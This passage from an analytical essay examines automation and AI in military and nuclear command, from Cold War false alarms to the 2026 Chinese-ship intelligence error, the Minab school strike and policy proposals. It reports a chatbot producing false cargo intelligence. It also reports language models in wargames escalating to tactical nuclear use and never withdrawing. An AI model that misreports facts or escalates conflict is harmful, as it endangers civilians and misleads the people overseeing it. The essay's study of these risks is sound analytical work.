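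The crew failed to take in correct information from the machine, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. Many more people died than in the Patriot incidents. Giving people more of the identification work would not have helped, since people had made the mistake. A rule against firing unless the system's and the crew's classifications agreed might have prevented the deaths. It would not have helped in either Patriot shootdown, because those crews simply adopted the software's answer.

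The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of organisation. The two systems protected different things in different wars, 15 years apart, and nobody has published how often each crew type corrected its machine. Some of the Navy manual's caution may have been a response to the *Vincennes* disaster three years earlier. Even that manual set a dangerous default for when time was short and an aircraft did not send the right identification signal: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

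### False alarms at NORAD

Patriot crews saw thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The imbalance in nuclear warning is even greater, because every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false. The important factor in each case was whether people had a way to question the alarm that was independent of its cause.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD indicated a large Soviet strike. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on government documents and histories, missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews prepared to take off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellites had not confirmed the attack, and officials decided they did not need to act immediately. A technician had put a training tape of a simulated attack into a computer that was in operational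 use.

The tape's makers had designed it to look like a real attack. The false attack appeared exactly as operators had been trained to expect, so studying the display more carefully would not have exposed it. Satellite data could show that the display was wrong because the tape had not affected the satellites.

More manual assessment would have made little difference, since people were already doing the assessing. Isolation would have helped a great deal, because the technician's mistake would have been harmless if the training equipment had been physically unable to send data to the operational displays. Most arguments for air gaps concern intruders, but here an air gap would have protected the organisation from its own data.

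The warning system reported Soviet missiles again on 3 June 1980 and once more three days later. Bomber crews started their engines and the airborne command post taxied into position. Commanders suspended the alerts when the warning systems showed no further signs of an attack. The Defense Department later blamed a failed computer chip.

A faulty chip in one part of the system could not make the other parts show an attack, so people had reason to doubt the warning. Replacing the computer with people reading messages over the telephone would have removed this fault but added delays and other mistakes. An automatic check of the displays against the sensor data might have caught the error sooner. In both years, the forces that moved in response could also have alarmed the Soviet Union, so even a false alarm caught within minutes did some harm.

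In earlier alarms, the evidence against an attack came from varied sources. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as dozens of Soviet missiles, and officials doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost contact with both that radar and NORAD and feared an attack had begun. A single failed telephone switch had cut off both, because the telephone company had not provided the separate circuits it had promised. The scare ended when the crew of a bomber circling over Greenland contacted the radar station.

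Safeguards against false alarms were sometimes weaker than they appeared. During the Cuban missile crisis, a test tape and a passing satellite confused radar operators in New Jersey, who reported a missile heading for Florida. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not operating. NORAD learned that the alarm was false when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

Officials worried that people were getting used to false alarms. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident, "There is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me." Crews who see many false alarms may either dismiss a real warning or, like the captain of the *McCain*, switch to another mode without knowing its risks.

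### Petrov's decision

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to recognize as false. A satellite indicated that the United States had launched five missiles, while relations between the two countries were very tense. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his commanders. The equipment passed its checks, and procedure then called for him to report an attack, but he reported a false alarm.

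Petrov was right to report a false alarm, but he did not know that at the time. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds as missile launches. Unlike the chip that caused the 1980 false alarm, the satellite had not malfunctioned, so checking that the equipment worked could not have revealed the error.

Petrov's independent information was his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin. He doubted that the United States would start one with only five missiles. He also relied on instinct. Such knowledge is much weaker evidence than a second sensor's reading, because it cannot show whether missiles are in the air, and an enemy who knew about it could exploit it by beginning with a small strike. It was still useful because the sunlight that caused the false alarm could not affect it.

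The Petrov case is the best evidence for leaving warning assessment to people. Software that followed the written procedure would have reported an attack. Designers could write a rule that treats a very small attack as suspicious, but only if they thought of it beforehand. Petrov could dismiss the alarm without anyone having foreseen that sunlight on clouds might cause it. Yet the outcome depended on who was on duty. Another officer might have followed the procedure, and one who trusted his instincts as much as Petrov did might someday dismiss a real attack. Training officers to compare warnings with the political situation would make such judgement depend less on luck.

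A working second sensor can do the same job more dependably. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin activated the case that would have let him order a launch. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields detected no launches, and Russian leaders concluded that there was no attack. Norway had announced the rocket launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the right people. More automation in passing on that notice might have prevented the alarm.

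### The cases compared

The last column of the table below is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. It treats isolation and giving more work to people separately because they would have had different effects in 1979.

| Case | What failed | What caught it | Would less automation have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The crew misread correct data | Nothing in time | No difference, or harmful |
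| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Software misclassified an aircraft and the crew accepted it | Nothing in time | Perhaps, with better-trained crews |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | A false track, and an order that set off automatic fire | Nothing in time | Probably, if firing had needed separate approval |
| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | A mistaken transfer of steering, then mismatched throttles | Nothing in time | Harmful for the steering; levers would have helped with the throttles |
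| NORAD, 1979 | Training data reached operational displays | Satellites did not confirm an attack | Isolation would have helped; more manual work, little difference |
| NORAD, 1980 | A computer chip | Warning systems showed no further signs of attack | Little difference |
| Soviet warning, 1983 | A satellite misread sunlight | Petrov's judgement | Yes: leaving the assessment to a person helped |
| Russian warning, 1995 | Radar data were ambiguous and a notice went astray | Satellites saw no other launches | Little difference, or harmful |

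All four cases in which the error went uncaught ended in deaths, and all four nuclear alarms ended safely. The surviving record cannot show how often nuclear warning safeguards fail, because an uncaught false alarm might have led to a war, after which there might have been no investigation. The safe outcomes therefore do not show that nuclear warning has better safeguards than warships or air defence.

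Investigators examine accidents that happened, but averted accidents seldom leave a record. Suppose a navy automates half of its 100 ships, and the two halves are otherwise alike. Over ten years, the manual ships have six collisions. The automated ships have three, two of them because sailors misunderstood the software. Investigators would write two reports blaming automation but none about the five collisions it prevented. The successes of manual control are also easy to miss, because an operator who quietly corrects a machine's mistake usually gives nobody a reason to investigate.

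Even known faults can go unrecorded. Engineers on the *McCain* were calling its navigation system unstable by March 2017, but Miller and colleagues found that the Navy's database for problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning it until 2018, after ten people had died. Hawley heard of Patriot near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army was celebrating the system's success. The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns to take nuclear missiles off high alert, so it has an interest in publicising close calls. It thinks many American incidents probably remain secret and notes that only a few Soviet and Russian ones are public.

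Automated equipment may also look worse because it keeps better records. The *McCain*'s digital logs let investigators reconstruct changes of control to the second and contradict sailors who denied touching the controls. A mistake with a mechanical lever, or a warning officer's private doubts, would leave no comparable record. To compare automated and manual systems fairly, a military would have to log when a person overrules a machine and when a machine blocks a person's mistake, even if nothing went wrong afterwards.

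## AI in command: incidents and simulations

The software behind the Patriot and NORAD failures followed rules that engineers had written. American commanders now also use language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce fluent answers that nobody wrote in advance. By late 2026 there was evidence from two serious non-nuclear errors in the war with Iran, and from simulations in which language models or people faced a nuclear crisis.

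### How far AI has spread

As Scharre and Depp observed, most of the Pentagon's use of AI is still outside nuclear command. Outside it, AI is spreading fast. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy that aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, several officials said that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards.

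The most important of these tools is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. It began as a project to recognise objects in drone footage. An officer on the team pushed to turn it into a shared digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, the journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment in an interview. Maven now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026, and it supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

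These tools can already influence what a President hears about an enemy, and some commanders want to go further. Al-Sibai reports in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* that Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has heard senior commanders ask for an AI system that could analyse the results of past wargames and give them the solution in a crisis.

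### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, as CNN reported on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report went out to the rest of the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when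 officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN based its report on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. No one outside the government knows exactly what the analyst asked, or whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real entry in the manifest. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

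Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's report leaves unclear how officials caught the error, which is the most important gap in the account. If the military always re-examines the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, although later than it should have. But if one officer happened to be curious, the outcome depended on luck, as it partly did with Petrov in 1983. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the services had no joint guidelines for catching them. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct, so the case can't show how often such errors occur.

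It also can't show that analysts would have done better without AI. In 1993 American officials were convinced that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors found none on board. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what the assessment is based on.

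People made every decision in this chain. An analyst chose to consult the chatbot, accepted its answer and sent the report. Commanders believed the report and ordered the operation. A rule that only a human may order the use of a weapon would have changed nothing, because the commanders who gave the order were human and were acting on a mistaken belief.

An air gap would not have helped either, since the chatbot already had classified data and no intruder was involved. A second analyst who worked from the manifest and the intercepts, and reached a conclusion before seeing the chatbot's, would have had a good chance of noticing the discrepancy. An analyst who read only the finished report would have had no reason to doubt it. Ships are slow, so the delay from an independent check would probably have mattered little even if the cargo had been real, but in missile warning the same check might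 use up all the time available.

The second use of AI, for formatting, may have done as much harm as the first. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. When analysts had to write such reports by hand, a polished report was some evidence that a person had worked through the material. That is no longer true, so readers need other evidence, such as a label showing which statements came from a model and which sources a person has checked. Labels would restore some of the lost information without removing the software.

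### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings, so most of what follows comes from anonymous officials.

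The origin of the error is the least disputed part of the incident. The American target database still listed the school building as military. The building had once belonged to the neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

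An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry.

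Minab is therefore hard to use as evidence for de-automation. The central database was a legacy system that people maintained by hand, and it was separate from a newer tool that had the correct information. Nobody had designed that separation as a safeguard, and it kept out a correction that might have saved more than 150 lives. An automatic link that flagged the conflict for an analyst would probably have helped more than another isolated machine.

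Sources disagree about what AI contributed. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a first-day target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays this account and the retired general David Petraeus's view that a person made the final decision. The people who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the analysts who build target lists years ahead. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make the analysts' error, which was to miss publicly available information about the school and subtle changes in satellite images.

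These accounts are compatible. Analysts left a false entry in the database, Maven passed it on, and officers who trusted Maven did not question it. The same thing can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners misidentified the building and the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not show where the embassy was. Maven could not have created the outdated entry for Minab, but it may have made people less likely to notice it.

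Pace is the most plausible reason. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. EconoTimes reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Even if the error rate stays the same, the number of errors grows with the number of strikes. Suppose one in 200 database entries wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 50 sites a day would hit such a building about once every four days, and a force that strikes 1,000 would hit about five a day.

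Checking was still possible at that pace, however. The United States chose when to start the war, and the school had been on file for more than a decade. If a person needed an hour to compare each entry with recent images and public maps, 25 people could check 1,000 targets in one working week, and about 80 people could check all 13,000 in a month. That is a small number of people for a military of that size, although qualified people might be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the project that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

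The military also had procedures that might have caught the error. Target vetting, an optional step, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone did it. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. A military that uses software to produce target lists faster needs more people to check them, or at least the same number, but here the checking was getting weaker when the faster software arrived.

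O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, who says such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged. He warns that AI which merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". He cares most about whether anyone checks the results afterwards, because a military that does not check cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

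Human approval can also become a formality. Keating cites reports by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected members of Hamas, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. If the reports are accurate, the soldiers met the requirement for human approval but caught few of the errors that approval was meant to prevent.

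The military responded to Minab mainly with more automation. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. The military also added more public information to the process and tightened the review of planned targets before a strike.

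Using public information is probably the most valuable change, because errors in a military database do not carry over to a street map or a school's website. Reassessing the same outdated records with better software would help much less. No one has published figures on how many errors the new checks catch, or on whether analysts look less carefully now that software is also used.

There is little evidence on Maven's wider effect. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied its early use in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. That harm rose when the military introduced Maven, though other changes in the campaign could explain the rise. The finding is still a reason not to assume that better data processing will protect civilians by itself.

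### Language models in simulated crises

No government is known to have let a language model run a nuclear crisis, so researchers have used games to see what one would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models from OpenAI with 214 national security experts, who played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers gave the models the same scenario and asked them to make a team's choices. In some runs, the models first simulated the players' discussion.

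The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on the model used and on whether it simulated a discussion first. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

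That last result is a reason for caution about using models to stand in for people. A planner who asks a model how a cautious enemy leader would respond, and then how a reckless one would, may get much the same answer both times. The broad agreement with experts is also dangerous, because a commander who finds the model's advice sensible on familiar questions may trust it on questions where it differs from expert judgment.

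In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

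In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks on cities and other strategic targets were rare. No model gave way to its opponent or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance.

Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and won none of them, but when it knew the game would end on a particular turn, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the games. This is probably the study's most useful finding for nuclear command, because a missile attack imposes a deadline, and a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called the model cautious.

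Schneider has also tested AI systems in wargames and reached a similar view. Al-Sibai quotes her as saying, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She added that researchers don't really know why.

Payne's 95% figure is hard to interpret because no humans played the same game. People might have used nuclear weapons less often, but they also take risks in games that they would not take in life, and a game that scores territory rewards successful escalation. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison is stronger in this respect because experts faced the same scenario as the models, although the models were older and the experts also had nothing real at stake.

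Twenty-one games are also too few to rule much out. A model that would withdraw in 13% of games would still have about a one in twenty chance of never withdrawing in 21. The games are not a random sample of crises either, since one researcher wrote the scenarios, the list of actions and the instructions. Different instructions might have produced much more peaceful play.

A scripted game can show that a model is capable of a certain behaviour, and that changing one condition, such as a deadline, changes what it does. This is enough to refute the claim that a model will always be restrained. It can't show how often a deployed system would behave that way, because that system would have different instructions, different data and people around it. Developers also replace their models within months, so a result may not apply to the version a military buys.

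The games also test models in a role they do not have. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot misidentified some cargo but did not recommend a boarding, and it was people who escalated. A more relevant experiment would give a model a false or ambiguous report, have it brief a team of officers, and measure how often they noticed the problem compared with a team that read the raw material. The experiments on automated aids suggest that the officers would often miss it, but those experiments used much simpler tasks.

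### Automating retaliation in a crisis

Governments may abandon peacetime restraint once they are frightened. According to Andersen's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Schneider devised a relevant wargame in 2018, and groups that included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers had played it 115 times by 2023.

The players act as the US President and Cabinet. A territorial conflict has become a war, and the enemy is considering a nuclear first strike. The players then learn that the enemy has a new cyberweapon that may be able to penetrate the system connecting the President to the nuclear forces, so an order to retaliate may never arrive.

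Some players responded by letting officers at the missile sites decide for themselves whether to launch. In many games, players who feared losing control altogether wanted to fully automate the launch, with an algorithm deciding when to retaliate. Schneider told Andersen that this unsettled her most. She thinks leaders may turn to AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding how uncertain the algorithms are.

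Andersen gives no figure for how many games ended this way. The game was deliberately short and stressful, and players could ask for automation without explaining how it would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis was over. A real President who asked for such a machine would have advisers to point out that it did not exist. The result is therefore good evidence of an impulse to automate, but weak evidence of what a government would do.

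The Soviet Union had years to consider the same problem, and it built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and for the loss of contact with the leadership. Andersen writes that the system would then have launched the remaining missiles. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it would instead have passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer operating it. If the second account is right, Soviet planners left the final decision to a person even though they badly wanted retaliation to be certain.

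The United States has no such system, though Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, two American specialists in military education, called for one in 2019. They argued that faster weapons could leave a President too little time to order retaliation, and that an AI able to make launch decisions would solve this problem. Their article is an exception to Lin's remark that he knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch. When asked about the idea at the time, Shanahan said nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

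Schneider's players wanted automation because they no longer trusted their communications. They feared failing at the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and they gave up much of the "never" half to protect it. They would have had much less reason to automate if they had believed their launch network would survive a cyberattack. Isolated communications may therefore help keep people in charge of the launch decision, but only if leaders trust them, and leaders do not have good grounds to trust a network that nobody has fully tested.

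How quickly a government could abandon its restraint also matters. If software already assesses an attack, selects a response and prepares the order, a frightened leader might remove the last human step by changing a setting, much as a Patriot crew can switch from semi-automatic to automatic fire. If the launch requires two people to turn switches by hand, no one can automate it during a thirty-minute crisis. A physical barrier is more likely than a policy to survive the pressure that Schneider's game creates, but the people at the switches could still be dead or out of contact.

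### Automated threats

Besides acting out of fear, a government might automate to help it coerce others. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could help in this way. They surveyed members of the British Parliament and the general public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

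Ordinary nuclear threats between nuclear powers are hard to believe, because carrying one out would provoke devastating retaliation and break a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. A leader can still decide not to carry out the threat. If a machine will launch regardless, the leader can no longer back down, and the other side has to take the threat more seriously.

The advantage of an automated threat comes from giving up human control, which is a problem for advocates of restraint. A government that keeps people in charge of its own weapons does not reduce a rival's temptation to automate, and it might even look easier to intimidate. Still, NATO would gain little by automating in return, because two automated threats could turn one false alarm into a war that neither side wanted.

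Answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to defend an ally. The respondents also knew that the threat was automated because the researchers told them, whereas Russia would have to convince NATO that the machine existed, that it worked and that no one in Moscow could switch it off. Any government would be reluctant to give up the ability to stop its own nuclear weapons, and an opponent who knew that would suspect a hidden switch. The worst outcome might be a machine that NATO only half believed in, since it could fail to deter NATO and still launch.

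## Rules and proposals for limiting AI in nuclear command

Governments have mostly responded to the dangers of AI in nuclear command by promising to keep people in control. Their promises cover the decision to launch much more clearly than the warning, analysis and advice that lead up to it.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." about nuclear use (quoted in Lin). The word "informing" matters most, because a President learns of an attack through warning data and advice. But Lin finds it unclear whether the loop includes the assessment of early-warning data. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether a person could simply deliver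 an algorithm's recommendation to attack. An officer who carried a printout to the President would technically be in the loop. The review is executive policy, so a later administration can change it without asking Congress.

Britain and France adopted similar wording in a joint paper with the United States in July 2022. In its own AI strategy, published the month before, Britain promised only "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever use it makes of AI in its strategic systems. That promise would allow software to do all the analysis as long as a prime minister kept political control.

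In Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Saltini and Pan report. The Chinese account adds the words "instead of AI". The statement is narrower than the American review because it covers the decision but not what informs it. Neither government can check whether the other is complying. Lin points out that satellites could see the silos and submarines that older treaties limited, but they can't see software. Even an on-site inspector would have to read the code a computer was actually running, and a government could disguise what that code was for.

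In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence policy law, Congress made it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (section 1638, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). These safeguards include the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Execution comes after the President has decided, so the policy does not address how he comes to believe that an attack is under way. It also carries no penalty or ban on funding.

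The same section mildly encourages the use of AI in early warning. Congress saw AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, which might mean little more than protecting them from hackers. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, reads it more broadly. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the policy allows AI in early warning as long as people keep the final decision.

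The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act became law on 18 December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists its notable nuclear provisions, and none of them concerns AI or human control of a launch. One provision makes permanent the requirement that the Air Force deploy at least 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles. This makes it harder to give up some of the missiles to reduce the pressure to launch on warning, and with it the danger from false warnings.

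The 2026 act contains general rules on military AI. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon must develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A tool for a small group of warning officers could easily fall below that number. SACCS, which carries launch orders, had 175 users in 2016.

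The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the 2027 defense act would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House passed its own version of the act by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In late October, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging lawmakers to add limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

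The proposed ban would be easy to obey, since hardly anyone wants a computer to make the launch decision, but it would be harder to drop in a crisis than a policy that a President can change alone. The draft would also create a repository where the Pentagon would record failures and near misses of autonomous and AI systems, and this may prove more useful than the ban. The Army and Navy did not routinely record such problems when Patriot crews and the *McCain*'s engineers first noticed them. However, the committee would leave the testing of these systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

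### Speed as a policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, by contrast, puts speed ahead of perfect alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Basumallik and colleagues quote his view that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

For much of the Pentagon's work, Hegseth may be right. A supply office that gets a useful tool a year early can correct the tool's mistakes as they appear, and delay has drawbacks too. The argument fails for nuclear warning, where one mistake could be irreversible. His strategy covers military AI in general, but it can affect nuclear decisions even if nobody installs AI in a nuclear system, because it speeds up the intelligence and planning offices that supply much of what a President hears.

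A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its procurement so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models. That period ended in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Commanders may therefore come to depend on some models before anyone has assessed them as Congress asked.

### Keeping AI out of warning

Klare and Liang come closest to arguing for exclusion. In their 2024 brief for the Arms Control Association, they call it premature to rely on machine-learning algorithms to analyse patterns in early-warning data. Developers have very little real data on nuclear operations, so they would have to train the software on simulations. A program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn warning signs that don't indicate an attack in the real world. It could then mistake a conventional strike, or a single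 nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. An enemy might also tamper with the training data.

Klare and Liang also propose a "firebreak" between the systems that give warning and those that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry the result from one to the other. This would prevent accidents like the one in which a Patriot launcher fired because an officer did not realise that the next step was automatic. It would do much less against a false belief, since the person may pass on the machine's conclusion unchanged. The false report about a Chinese ship nearly led to a boarding even though people handled it at every stage.

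Excluding AI could also make missile warning worse. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that analysts may struggle to keep up with the growing amount of satellite and radar data during a crisis. Existing systems already use software to detect and track missiles, so a ban on AI would restrict only which kinds of software they can use. If officers miss a faulty sensor that a better program would have detected, the ban contributes to the false alarm.

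Supporters of exclusion can reply that engineers can read the rules in conventional software and follow its path from input to output, which they generally cannot do with a learned model. This argument is persuasive for a program that judges whether a launch is an attack, but weak for one that flags a faulty sensor, because a technician can test the sensor.

### Deciding function by function

Lin would judge each use of AI separately, weighing its benefits against the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe. He considers a use less risky if mistakes do little harm, if businesses already do something similar, and if people have time to review the output and a clear fact to check it against. He also considers the risk lower if people can carry on without the AI and if an independent mechanism can stop the worst outcome.

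Predicting which missile parts are about to fail meets most of these conditions, but judging whether an attack is under way meets few. The stakes are extremely high, businesses do nothing comparable, officers have only minutes to decide, and nobody can be sure whether the attack is real until warheads land or fail to arrive.

Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons, and software could search the incoming records and flag warning signs for a human reviewer. AI might also confirm a person's identity from behaviour such as gait. Both uses would support two-person control, provided that reviewers did not assume an officer was reliable just because the software had flagged nothing.

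Lin's main example of a bad use is less convincing. He argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the 1979 training tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies all the data that a real attack would. But the tape did not affect the satellites, and their data gave officials reason to doubt the alarm. An AI that took its data from the computer running the tape would have misclassified it. One with a direct link to the satellites might have detected the conflict within seconds. How much such a tool helps may depend more on how it is connected to the sensors than on whether it uses machine learning.

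A more serious problem with judging one function at a time is that acceptable uses can add up to an unacceptable system. Suppose one program picks missiles out of radar data, another merges the tracks, a third writes a summary and a fourth lists the President's options. A reviewer might approve each because a person checks its output. Yet each of those people would be checking one program's work against another's, and the result would be close to the fully automated chain that Lin finds worrying. He could answer that he also wants governments to judge AI together with their forces, doctrine and command arrangements. That would reveal the problem only if somebody has the authority to examine the whole chain.

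### Automation as a safeguard

Some people think more automation would make an accidental war less likely. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

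Past false alarms are a rough test of these ideas. A program that looked for broken equipment might well have caught the faulty chip in 1980. It would probably have missed the problem in 1983, when sunlight set off a false alarm from a Soviet satellite that was working properly. In 1995, a comparison with known missiles could have made things worse, because the Norwegian research rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine.

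A filter can also dismiss a real attack, which breaks the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Its record would reveal little about this risk, because every past alarm was false and a program that labelled them all false would have a perfect score. Engineers can test whether software recognises a missile, because countries launch missiles and space rockets every year, but they have no real cases for testing whether it recognises the start of a nuclear war. Agahi makes a similar distinction and doubts that AI systems understand the political context well enough to judge a threat. The best response is to let the software lower an alarm's priority and display the reasons, but never remove the alarm from the officer's screen.

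Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership, is the best-known case of automation meant to give leaders time. Depp and Scharre explain that a leader who doubted a warning could wait, because his forces would retaliate even if the warning was real and he was killed. Perimeter would also wait a set period for a signal from senior commanders before passing launch authority to a junior officer.

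The danger is that a false detection could coincide with a loss of contact. One cause can produce several such failures, as in 1961, when a single telephone switch cut Strategic Air Command off from NORAD and a radar station. There is little public evidence that Perimeter made leaders more patient. The Soviet Union reportedly built it in the 1980s, but Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear case during the 1995 alarm. He may have felt able to wait because of Perimeter, or it may have been switched off.

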